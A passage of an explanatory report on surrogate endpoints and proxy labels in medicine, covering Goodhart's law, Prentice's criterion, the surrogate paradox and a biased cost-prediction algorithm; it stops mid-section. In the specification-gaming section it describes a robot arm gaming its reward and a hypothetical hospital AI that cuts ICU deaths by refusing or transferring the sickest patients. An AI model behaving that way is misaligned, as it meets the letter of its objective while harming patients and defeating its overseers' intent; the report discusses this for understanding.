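# Surrogate endpoints and proxy labels in medicine: when the measure improves and the patient does not

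## Patient outcomes, stand-in measures and Goodhart's law

Medicine aims to help people live longer and feel better, but doctors, drug regulators and hospitals usually have to make decisions before they can see whether patients have benefited. So they rely on stand-in measures, such as a blood test, a scan or a billing record. Researchers call a stand-in a surrogate endpoint when they use it to judge a treatment in a clinical trial, and a proxy label when they train a computer model to predict it. Some stand-ins, including blood pressure, have proved reliable, but in other cases the measure improved, or a model predicted it accurately, while patients gained nothing or were harmed.

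Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes takes rosiglitazone and her blood glucose falls, as it did for patients in the drug's clinical trial. She cannot feel the change, but it matters to her because doctors expect lower glucose to protect her eyes, kidneys and heart. The drug may have harmed her heart instead. The European Union later withdrew it over concern about cardiovascular events, and *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* uses it as a warning against reading too much into a surrogate.

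A health system may run a care-management programme, which gives extra help to people with complex needs. If there are too few places, it may give them to the patients whom a commercial algorithm predicts will cost the most. A man with several chronic illnesses may have low bills because he has always had trouble getting to see a doctor. If the algorithm correctly predicts that his bills will stay low, the place goes to somebody healthier whose care costs more. According to the summary in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), one such algorithm was widely used in the United States, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

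### Definitions

The usual American definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. Examples are pain, the ability to walk and death. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates normal biology, disease or a response to treatment, but is not a measure of how a person feels, functions or survives. One example is HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin), a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months.

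An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that a trial's investigators analyse to answer their question. A surrogate endpoint replaces a clinical outcome because researchers expect it to predict benefit or harm. The working group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has strong evidence from clinical data that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological case but too little clinical data to be validated, and a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

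The boundary between surrogates and patient outcomes is less clear than the glossary suggests. In *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints*, Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2023) discuss aducanumab and lecanemab, two drugs for early Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid plaque in the brain is clearly a biomarker. A score for memory and daily functioning measures something patients notice, but it also stands in for what may happen years later, such as moving into a care home or dying early. Researchers call this an intermediate outcome. When Ciani and colleagues asked 28 people at a consensus meeting to classify such outcomes from real trials, 72 percent called giving up smoking a surrogate and 24 percent did not. For spontaneous vaginal birth, 25 percent called it a surrogate and 61 percent did not. In a later survey, patients and the experts who assess treatments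 for health systems were more likely than clinicians and regulators to call these outcomes surrogates.

This disagreement is one reason there is no single figure for how common surrogates are. Ciani and colleagues put the share of published trials with a surrogate as the main outcome between 20 and 80 percent, depending on the definition. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, which found that 17 percent used a surrogate as the main outcome and that only a third of the reports on those trials discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Here "surrogate endpoint" covers intermediate outcomes as well as biomarkers.

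In machine learning, developers train a prediction model on past records, each of which pairs facts about a patient with a recorded answer, called the label. If the quantity that matters is missing from the records, they use another recorded quantity instead, called a proxy label. In this report, "proxy" on its own means either a surrogate endpoint or a proxy label.

### Why anyone uses a stand-in

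Investigators use stand-in measures in trials mainly to save time and money. Deaths and strokes have many causes, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, so one treatment shifts the total only a little and investigators need many patients to detect the shift. They need even more when the events are rare. Suppose 2 percent of patients die during a trial without a drug and 1.5 percent die with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, investigators need about 10,800 patients in each group. If the same drug shifts a blood measure by half a standard deviation (the typical spread between patients), they need only about 63 in each group to detect that shift.

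Surrogates are convenient because they respond strongly to treatment. In *The idolatry of the surrogate*, Yudkin, Lipska and Montori (2011) observe that outcomes such as vision loss generally respond much less. A doctor who relies on the surrogate may therefore expect too much, even of a treatment that works.

Developers of prediction models use stand-in measures for a different reason, which is that the data are already on file. Hospital databases have bills, diagnosis codes and admissions for every patient, but no column for "need for care". Access to care, treatment and measurement habits all affect those records. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a model can therefore predict the records accurately and still learn a distorted picture of the patient's condition.

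### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds an explanation of how the measure fails, separating four mechanisms that often occur together.

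The simplest is regressional. A proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus some error, so whoever selects for a high $M$ also selects for a high error. A clinic that treats the people with the highest single blood-pressure readings will pick some who were merely having a tense morning. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, and the error averages zero, the expected value of the goal at a given score is

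$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma_G$ the spread of the goal and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the spread of the error. Say that true pressures vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points and readings of the same person with one of 10. The fraction is then 225/325, or 0.69, and somebody who reads 30 points above average is on average about 21 points above it. The reading exaggerates, but it still points the right way.

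That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error under other distributions. If very large errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score among the top scorers goes with a *lower* value of the goal.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches a range where the familiar relationship no longer holds. Among overweight adults, lower weight tends to go with better health, but selecting the very lightest people in a population picks out those wasting away from cancer or starvation. The relationship may have been an approximation that was accurate only near the middle of the range, or different processes may operate at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data and describes it as harder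 to anticipate than the regressional variant, because the relationship can change sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes and changes the proxy without changing the goal, although the two had previously moved together for causal reasons. Yudkin and colleagues mention drugs that improve patients' cholesterol profiles without reducing cardiovascular events. More data on the relationship between cholesterol and heart disease in untreated people would not necessarily have revealed this. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a causal failure can occur even when the person intervening understood the original relationship correctly, because the intervention changes that relationship.

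The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. New Zealand set hospitals a six-hour target for stays in the emergency department. *Beyond Targets* describes the purpose as preventing inappropriately long waits, for which six hours was only a proxy. A hospital can meet such a target by moving a patient to another bed while the patient is still waiting for treatment.

### A goal, a proxy and an optimiser

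Each of these cases has a goal, a proxy that correlates with the goal, and an optimiser, meaning any person or process that pushes the proxy in the desired direction or picks whatever scores best on it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) find this arrangement in school examinations, the brain's reward system and the mating of peafowl. They call the result "proxy failure", though the failure need not be total. In their account, using an imperfect proxy creates pressure away from the goal, and the proxy and the goal diverge where nothing in the system restrains that pressure.

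The patients from the opening fit the scheme as follows.

| | Drug judged by blood glucose | Programme filled by predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer complications, longer life | Extra help for the sickest patients |
| Proxy | HbA1c | Future spending |
| Optimiser | Developers, regulators and doctors who favour drugs that lower HbA1c | The training procedure that fits the model to spending, and the programme that enrols the top scorers |
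| Action on the proxy | The drug lowers it | The algorithm predicts it and ranks patients by it |

### Changing a proxy and ranking by it

A treatment changes the proxy, while a prediction algorithm only ranks people by it, so a proxy that is good enough for ranking can still be a poor way to judge a treatment. For example, body temperature is a decent guide to which patients on a ward have an infection, and a nurse will do well to examine those with the highest temperatures first. But paracetamol lowers temperature without killing the bacteria, so a lower temperature after a dose doesn't show that the infection is improving.

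DeMets and colleagues repeat an old maxim, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Doctors can judge a drug by a proxy only if the drug's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. The prediction has to account for effects that bypass the proxy, such as a side effect on the heart that a glucose test cannot detect. Statisticians have turned this requirement into formal criteria.

The care programme uses spending to rank patients, so the order by spending has to match the order by need, even between patients who differ in race, income or distance from a hospital. Low spending does not have to cause good health, because the programme does not try to improve health by lowering bills. Spending depends on access to care as well as illness. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "ignored additional cause" for a factor that affects the metric but has no bearing on the goal. Where such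 a factor behaves like ordinary noise, they count the result as a worse case of regressional Goodhart. Poor access to care differs from ordinary noise because it can push the spending of a whole group in one direction.

Goodhart's law may not be the right name for the care programme's failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between a measure and its goal to collapse, but spending was already a skewed guide to need before anyone trained a model on it. The algorithm then used that skewed measure to allocate places.

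The distinction between changing and ranking also becomes less clear over time. The central argument of *AI as an intervention* is that a prediction helps patients only through the actions it changes. Patients who get a place receive more care, which alters their bills, and those bills may become training data for the model's next version. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* warns that the strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that modifies the complex environment in which it is deployed.

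### Is it gaming if nobody cheats?

In *Specification gaming*, the computer scientists Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* imagines a medical equivalent in which a hospital system with the objective of minimising deaths in intensive care transfers out or refuses the sickest patients.

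People sometimes game a measure deliberately. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared bubonic plague paid a bounty for rat tails, and some residents began to breed rats. John and colleagues open with this story but argue that proxy failure does not require intentional gaming. The robot arm, for example, had no intentions. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm.

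So the term can apply even without cheating. The broad definition covers anything that scores well on the objective as written but fails the purpose behind it, and both opening cases qualify. Rosiglitazone did lower glucose, and the care-management algorithm, which did not use race as an input, did predict cost. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes the algorithm's bias as significant, "even if unintentionally" so.

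"Specification gaming" also has a narrower sense, which the cost algorithm does not fit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a definition in which an agent discovers an effective but *unintended* way to obtain reward. The cost algorithm predicted cost, which was the task its developers had set. The term is most useful where a system searches through many possible actions and finds one its designers had not foreseen, as the robot arm did. "Misspecified objective" describes the cost algorithm more exactly and keeps attention on the people who chose the objective.

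### How to read a trial result

Investigators test whether a treatment changes a clinical outcome by randomly assigning patients to the treatment or to a placebo or usual care. With enough patients, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference in deaths comes from the treatment or from luck.

Relative risk is the proportion of treated patients who have an event, divided by the proportion in the comparison group. If 30 of 1,000 treated patients die and 20 of 1,000 on placebo, the relative risk is 1.5. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur over time among patients who have not yet had one, so it reflects when events happen as well as whether they do. For both, 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means more events with the treatment.

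A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Investigators usually report a 95 percent interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For the 30 and 20 deaths above, the interval for the relative risk of death runs from about 0.86 to 2.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight benefit to more than double the risk. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.3 to 1.8, and the harm would be hard to dispute. A trial with 63 patients in each group, enough to detect the change in the blood measure, would see perhaps one or two deaths per group and so provide almost no information about survival.

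## The statistical theory of surrogate endpoints

A trial too small to compare death rates is useful only if doctors have reason to trust the measure it does record. It is not enough that patients with better values live longer. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave an example in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Kidney specialists had evidence that patients lived longer if they had a higher haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, which is usually low in people with kidney failure. Investigators compared a standard dose of epoetin, a drug that stimulates the production of red cells, with a higher dose meant to bring haematocrit up to normal. Within the two groups, a haematocrit 10 points higher went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The higher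 dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points. If that increase had lowered the risk as the pattern suggested, the death rate would have fallen by at least a quarter, but it rose by 30 percent.

The correlation was real, but it came from comparing different patients, and those with a high haematocrit may simply have been healthier. It could not show what a higher dose would do to the same patients. Fleming attributes the extra deaths to a separate effect of the drug, probably blood clots. Because of cases like this, Fleming and DeMets insisted in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome.

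### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave this requirement a mathematical form in 1989. Write $Z$ for the treatment (1 for treated patients, 0 for the comparison group), $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the outcome, with $T=1$ if the patient survives. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restate the criterion for a yes-or-no outcome like this one. It has two main parts:

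$$P(T=1\mid S)\neq P(T=1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T=1\mid S,Z)=P(T=1\mid S).$$

The first part means that $S$ carries some information about $T$. The second means that $T$ is independent of $Z$ given $S$, so once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient had the treatment does not change the prediction. If patients with a haematocrit of 40 on the standard dose have a 90 percent chance of surviving the year, then patients with a haematocrit of 40 on the high dose must have the same chance, and survival must also be equal between the doses at every other haematocrit value.

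To see why this helps, write the survival rate in each group as an average over surrogate values, where $f(s\mid Z)$ is the distribution of the surrogate in that group:

$$P(T=1\mid Z)=\int P(T=1\mid S=s,Z)\,f(s\mid Z)\,ds=\int P(T=1\mid S=s)\,f(s\mid Z)\,ds.$$

The second equality uses the independence condition. Treatment now appears only in $f(s\mid Z)$, so a treatment that does not change the surrogate's distribution cannot change survival.

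Investigators usually want the opposite inference, from a change in the surrogate to a change in survival, and this takes more. If $S$ has just two values, good (1) and bad (0), the criterion gives a simple product:

$$\text{effect on } T=\big[P(T=1\mid S=1)-P(T=1\mid S=0)\big]\times \text{effect on } S.$$

When a surrogate can take more than two values, a treatment might raise it in some patients and lower it in others so that the changes in survival cancel. Prentice excluded such cases with an extra assumption.

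The independence condition is hard to establish. A trial may find no significant difference between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence that no difference exists. Sometimes the condition clearly fails. Fleming and DeMets cite several HIV trials in which the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus attacks, did not capture the drugs' effect on AIDS symptoms or death.

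Even a successful check applies only to the treatment in the trial. Freedman and colleagues would extend the result to other treatments only if those act through the same pathway, which isn't always obvious. Atorvastatin improved patients' cholesterol and reduced deaths, strokes and heart attacks. When investigators added torcetrapib, a drug with a different mechanism, cholesterol improved further, but they stopped the trial early because more patients died.

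### The proportion of treatment effect explained

A surrogate that captures only part of a treatment's effect might still be useful, so Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much it captures. Estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, $\tau$. Then estimate it again while adjusting for the surrogate, in effect comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value, and call the result $\tau_a$. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

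$$1-\frac{\tau_a}{\tau}.$$

If adjustment makes the effect vanish, the proportion is 1, as Prentice's criterion requires. If adjustment changes nothing, it is 0.

Freedman and colleagues used the example of a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9 percent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 8.8 percent of those on placebo. The treatment effect, on the logarithmic scale of the statistical model, was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol one year into the trial and −0.131 after it. Cholesterol therefore explained half the effect, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 7 percent to 591 percent, which they conceded was too wide to be informative.

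The interval is so wide because the calculation divides by a treatment effect that is itself uncertain. The drug's effect was only about twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Validating a surrogate in this way takes a larger trial than finding out whether the drug works. Freedman and colleagues calculated that when the effect is twice its standard error, investigators have at most a 39 percent chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of the effect, even if it truly explains all of it. The chance rises to 92 percent when the effect is four times its standard error, but the cholestyramine trial would have needed about three and a half times as many men to reach that ratio.

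More data would not remove the other difficulties. The "proportion" can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it isn't a true proportion. Suppose a drug prevents three deaths per hundred patients by improving the surrogate and causes two through a side effect. The net benefit is one death prevented, and the surrogate explains 300 percent of it. A trial reveals only the net effect, so if a drug has an unrelated benefit and an unrelated harm that cancel out, the surrogate appears to explain everything. Fleming gave a version of this at the Institute of Medicine forum, saying that a diabetes drug could reduce cardiovascular events by exactly the amount that its effect on HbA1c predicts and still have large effects by other routes.

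Adjusting for the surrogate can also mean comparing patients who are not alike. Some treated patients have a good surrogate value because of the treatment, while untreated patients with the same value reached it without help, and the two groups may differ in ways that affect survival. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as holding it fixed by experiment.

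The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin responded by comparing the same person with and without treatment. Under their requirement, which they called causal necessity, a treatment that does not change a person's surrogate must not change that person's outcome either. Prentice's criterion does not guarantee this. *Informed decision-making* explains that their approach sorts people by the surrogate values they would have both with and without treatment. But nobody can observe both values, so investigators have to infer who belongs in which group.

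### Four causal diagrams of failure

Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams to show how a marker that correlates well with the outcome can still fail as a surrogate. In the simplest, the disease affects both the marker and the outcome, but does not affect the outcome through the marker. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have higher CD4 counts are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Doctors can raise the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, but according to Fleming this has no effect on transmission. The count still helps identify the women most at risk.

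A surrogate can also mislead when a disease harms patients by several routes and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. Hospital patients who carry vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of drug-resistant bacteria, in the gut are at risk of bloodstream infection. Researchers wanted to test drugs by whether they cleared the gut, because a trial that counted bloodstream infections would need more than 1,000 patients. Fleming objected that the bacteria also live on the skin. A drug could clear the gut completely while infections from elsewhere continued, and the surrogate would exaggerate the drug's benefit.

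Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an effective treatment because it works by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planned to judge gamma-interferon, an immune-system protein, by whether it improved bacterial killing, partly because a placebo-controlled trial would mean giving half the children three placebo injections a week. They ran the placebo-controlled trial instead and counted infections. The treatment reduced serious infections by 70 percent but had no effect on the measure of bacterial killing, so they would have rejected it if they had relied on the surrogate.

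Fleming and DeMets consider the remaining diagram the most important. In it, the treatment affects the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease process, as the high dose of epoetin probably did by causing clots. Quinidine, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, is another example. In a combined analysis of six trials, 50 percent of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25 percent of those not taking it, but 2.9 percent of the quinidine patients died, compared with 0.8 percent of the others. CAST found a similar pattern with other rhythm drugs.

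The diagrams are harder to apply to a real drug than to a hypothetical one. Fleming and DeMets listed ten or so surrogates that had failed or might fail, and marked more than one diagram as plausible for nearly all of them. They called their explanations speculation because, even in hindsight, nobody fully understood the disease or the drug.

They also drew the best possible case, in which the surrogate lies on the only route from disease to outcome and the treatment acts entirely through it. Even then, a change in the surrogate can be too small or too brief to help patients. In 1996 they worried that this was true of the first protease inhibitors for HIV, which reduced the amount of virus in the blood substantially but only for a short time. By 2011 Fleming thought keeping the virus undetectable for a year was probably a fairly reliable surrogate in patients with very low CD4 counts.

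### The surrogate paradox

The most dangerous case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but makes patients worse, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) uses a causal definition from Chen, Geng and Jia (2007). Under this definition, the paradox occurs when the treatment has a positive average effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative average effect on the outcome.

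A harmful side effect can produce this, but the paradox can also occur when the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose the treatment turns $S$ from bad to good in 80 percent of people, but $S$ does not affect their survival. In the other 20 percent, the treatment turns $S$ from good to bad, and these people live if $S$ is good and die if it is bad.

The treatment changes $S$ from bad to good in 80 percent of people and from good to bad in the other 20 percent, so its average effect on $S$ is $0.8-0.2=+0.6$. Changing everyone's $S$ from bad to good would save only the 20 percent whose survival depends on $S$, so the average effect of $S$ on survival is $+0.2$. But the treatment makes $S$ bad in exactly those people and they die, so the average effect of the treatment on survival is $-0.2$.

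In a trial, this could look reassuring at first. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people and half of the larger group survive whatever happens.

| | Survivors among people with good $S$ | Survivors among people with bad $S$ | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 200 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Treated | 400 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 400 of 1,000 |

In both arms, people with good $S$ are 50 percentage points more likely to survive. Treatment quadruples the number of people with good $S$ but causes 200 more deaths.

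It is tempting to multiply the two average effects and expect a gain of $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. That would be right if the people whose surrogate responds were no more or less likely than others to be the people for whom it matters. For a two-valued surrogate that carries the whole effect, let $A$ be the treatment's effect on one person's $S$ and $B$ the effect of $S$ on that person's survival. Then

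$$E[AB]=E[A]\,E[B]+\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)=0.12-0.32=-0.20.$$

The covariance is negative because the treatment helps the surrogate where it is irrelevant and damages it where it is vital.

The example is extreme, but the arrangement doesn't have to be all or nothing. Yin and colleagues reproduce Chen and colleagues' invented numbers for a heart-rhythm drug. In 70 percent of patients, the drug raises the chance of a controlled rhythm from 2 to 99 percent, but control adds only one percentage point to survival. In the other 30 percent, the drug lowers the chance of control from 98 to 79 percent, and survival is 98 percent with control and zero without it. On average, the drug raises the chance of a controlled rhythm by 62 percentage points and control raises the chance of survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers the chance of survival by 5 points.

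When the treatment has no direct effect and the surrogate has only two values, the paradox can occur only if the treatment worsens the surrogate in some people or a better surrogate harms some people. Otherwise, $A$ and $B$ are never negative, so the average of their product is not negative either. Side effects seem to be the more common danger, at least among the cases that Fleming and DeMets collected.

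The 80/20 example also fails Prentice's criterion, even though the entire effect of treatment passes through the surrogate. Among people with good $S$, all the untreated survive but only half the treated do. The treatment effect is −0.2 before adjustment for $S$ and −0.5 after it, so the proportion explained is −150 percent.

Prentice's criterion can also hold when the surrogate is misleading. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives equations in which treatment raises $S$ by 1 and each unit of $S$ raises the outcome by 1, but treatment also directly lowers the outcome by 2, for a net harm of 1 unit. A hidden factor that raises $S$ and lowers the outcome is just strong enough to make treated and untreated patients with the same $S$ do equally well. The criterion then holds exactly and the proportion explained is 100 percent, although the harm comes entirely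 from the direct effect. The one warning in these data is that patients with higher $S$ do worse.

Some patients may be worse off even when the average effects are all favorable. In another example from Ma and colleagues, treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, improving the surrogate harms nobody, Prentice's criterion holds, and survival improves by 3 percentage points on average. The treatment still harms 23.5 percent of people through its direct effect on survival, while helping slightly more people than it harms.

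### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested asking about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? Might the people whose surrogate the treatment changes be different from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? Answering these questions requires medical judgement. Statisticians have also derived sets of formal conditions, each sufficient to rule out the paradox.

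| Sufficient conditions | Can data settle them? |
|---|---|
| Treatment shifts the whole distribution of $S$ towards better values; average outcomes rise with $S$ in at least one arm; at every value of $S$, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones | The shift in $S$ can be checked in any trial that measures $S$; the other two need a trial that also measured the outcome |
| Among people alike in every common cause of $S$ and the outcome, neither treatment nor a higher $S$ worsens the average outcome, and treatment never makes a high $S$ less likely | No, if any common cause is unmeasured |
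| $S$ and the outcome each have two values, treatment acts only through $S$, and the average effect of $S$ on the outcome exceeds a calculated threshold | The threshold can be calculated from data; the effect of $S$ must be known from other research, and the absence of a direct effect is an assumption |

The conditions in the top row work by a short chain of inequalities. Let $m_z(s)$ be the average outcome in arm $z$ among patients with surrogate value $s$, and let $F_z$ be the distribution of the surrogate in that arm. If $m_0$ rises with $s$, then

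$$\int m_1(s)\,dF_1(s)\;\ge\;\int m_0(s)\,dF_1(s)\;\ge\;\int m_0(s)\,dF_0(s).$$

The left side is the average outcome with treatment, and the right side is the average without it. The first step holds because treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients at each value of $S$. The second holds because the treatment moves patients towards values of $S$ where outcomes are better. In the 80/20 example the first step fails because, among people with good $S$, treated patients survive half as often as untreated patients. Anyone who had recorded both $S$ and survival would see this.

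Investigators can check all the conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox only in an earlier study that measured the outcome, such as survival. In that study they already know whether the treatment helped, so they do not need the surrogate. This is the central difficulty in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025). To rely on the result in a new trial, investigators must assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so the paradox may or may not occur when one fails.

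VanderWeele's formal conditions, in the middle row, are closer to what can go wrong. In the 80/20 example, group membership is the hidden common cause, and the treatment lowers $S$ in the smaller group. Investigators who don't know the groups exist cannot check for this.

Yin and colleagues tried to get further with data that somebody might actually have: surrogate and outcome under the old treatment from an earlier study, and the surrogate alone under the new one. If the treatment acts only through the surrogate, the paradox is impossible whenever the average effect of $S$ on the outcome is greater than the smaller of these two quantities:

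$$2P(T{=}1,S{=}1\mid Z{=}0)+P(T{=}0,S{=}0\mid Z{=}0),$$
$$P(S{=}0\mid Z{=}1)+P(T{=}1,S{=}1\mid Z{=}0).$$

For the numbers in the table of survivors, these are 0.8 and 0.4. The effect of $S$ on survival is only 0.2 and would have to exceed 0.4 for the data to exclude the paradox. Yin and colleagues call their condition "almost necessary", meaning that when it fails, the paradox occurs in some set of circumstances that fits the same data. The main difficulty in applying the condition is estimating the causal effect of $S$, which a correlation between surrogate and outcome does not establish.

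### Estimating the risk in a new trial

Researchers have recently begun to estimate how likely the paradox is, rather than only whether it can be ruled out. Hsiao and colleagues use an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome to assess a new trial that measured only the surrogate. They estimate the curve that relates surrogate values to average outcomes in each arm of the earlier study. They then generate several hundred random variations on those curves, apply each to the surrogate values in the new trial and calculate the resulting treatment effect. They call the share of negative effects the resilience probability. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because small departures from the earlier study would be enough to turn apparent benefit into harm.

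Two further measures come from the same simulations. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, so a positive bound suggests that harm is unlikely. The resilience set is the range of assumptions about how far the curves might vary that keep this bound at or above zero. Hsiao and colleagues cannot estimate from only one earlier study how much relationships differ between studies, so the researcher has to choose how much variation to allow. The set is useful because this choice is the method's main weakness.

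*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) removes this choice by estimating the variation from several earlier studies. In simulations with ten earlier studies of 100 patients per arm, the average estimated probability of the paradox was 57 percent when the true probability was 59 percent, and 3 percent when the true probability was 3 percent.

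Hsiao and Parast's test on real data is less convincing. They used trials comparing two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol, with a short symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. They treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and tested the method on two psychiatrists. For the first, risperidone looked better on the short questionnaire but worse on the long one, and for the second it looked better on both. Using 26 other psychiatrists as the earlier studies, the method put the probability of the paradox at 15 percent for the first and 2 percent for the second. Hsiao and Parast take this correct ordering as support for the method, but the standard errors were about 35 and 31 percentage points, far larger than the gap between the estimates. They also included psychiatrists with as few as six patients per drug, so chance could easily have produced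 the apparent paradox.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with an uncertainty that remains even in a perfect trial. In the 80/20 example, 200 untreated people and 800 treated people have good $S$. The treatment might have improved $S$ in 600 people and worsened it in nobody, or improved it in 800 and worsened it in 200. The counts in the two arms cannot show which happened, because nobody is in both arms.

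For a single surrogate, their measure of usefulness takes the form

$$R(\beta)=E[\Delta_T^2]-E[(\Delta_T-\beta\,\Delta_S)^2],$$

where $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_S$ are the treatment's effects on one person's outcome and surrogate, and $\beta$ is the weight given to the surrogate. $R$ is the reduction in squared error from using the surrogate to estimate each person's benefit. Ignoring the surrogate means setting $\beta=0$, which gives $R=0$, and a negative $R$ means that the surrogate is worse than nothing. Since $R$ depends on how the two arms match up person by person, Liu and colleagues find the lowest value it could take over a range of possible matchings, then choose the weight that makes this worst case as good as possible. When the data leave room for the surrogate and outcome to move in opposite directions, the weight shrinks towards zero.

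This caution makes the method somewhat less predictive when the surrogate is sound. Their example uses the change in kidney filtration rate over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. This is an easy test because the surrogate is so close to the outcome, and using it saves only six months. Fleming had made the same complaint about cancer recurrence as a surrogate for survival after colon surgery, writing that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least".

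Modern laboratory methods also produce thousands of candidate surrogates to choose from. In *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) look for surrogates among the activity levels of many genes, measured in several trials. For each gene, they calculate the probability that a randomly chosen treated person has a higher surrogate value than a randomly chosen untreated person, counting ties as half. They calculate the same probability for the outcome, and a smaller difference between the two indicates a better surrogate. They pool this difference across trials and keep a gene only if they can show that the difference is within a small margin, after correcting for the number of genes tested. They then combine the genes that pass into a single score and evaluate it on separate data. This evaluation includes trial-level association, the link between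 treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome across trials.

The 80/20 surrogate would fail this test badly. Its two probabilities, 0.8 for $S$ and 0.4 for survival, differ by 0.4, and Hughes and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 in their simulations. Their main application uses the antibody response to flu vaccination as the outcome. That response is also a surrogate, for protection against infection, so even if a gene score passed the test, we would still need evidence that vaccines that improve the score prevent more flu.

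## Why an accurate prediction of a proxy label can rank patients wrongly

Filling a care programme's places by predicted cost works only if ranking patients by cost puts them in the same order as ranking them by need. If the two orders differ, an algorithm can predict every patient's bill correctly and still rank the patients wrongly by need.

### Need plus a gap

Write the recorded label $L$ as need $N$ plus a gap $G$:

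$$L=N+G.$$

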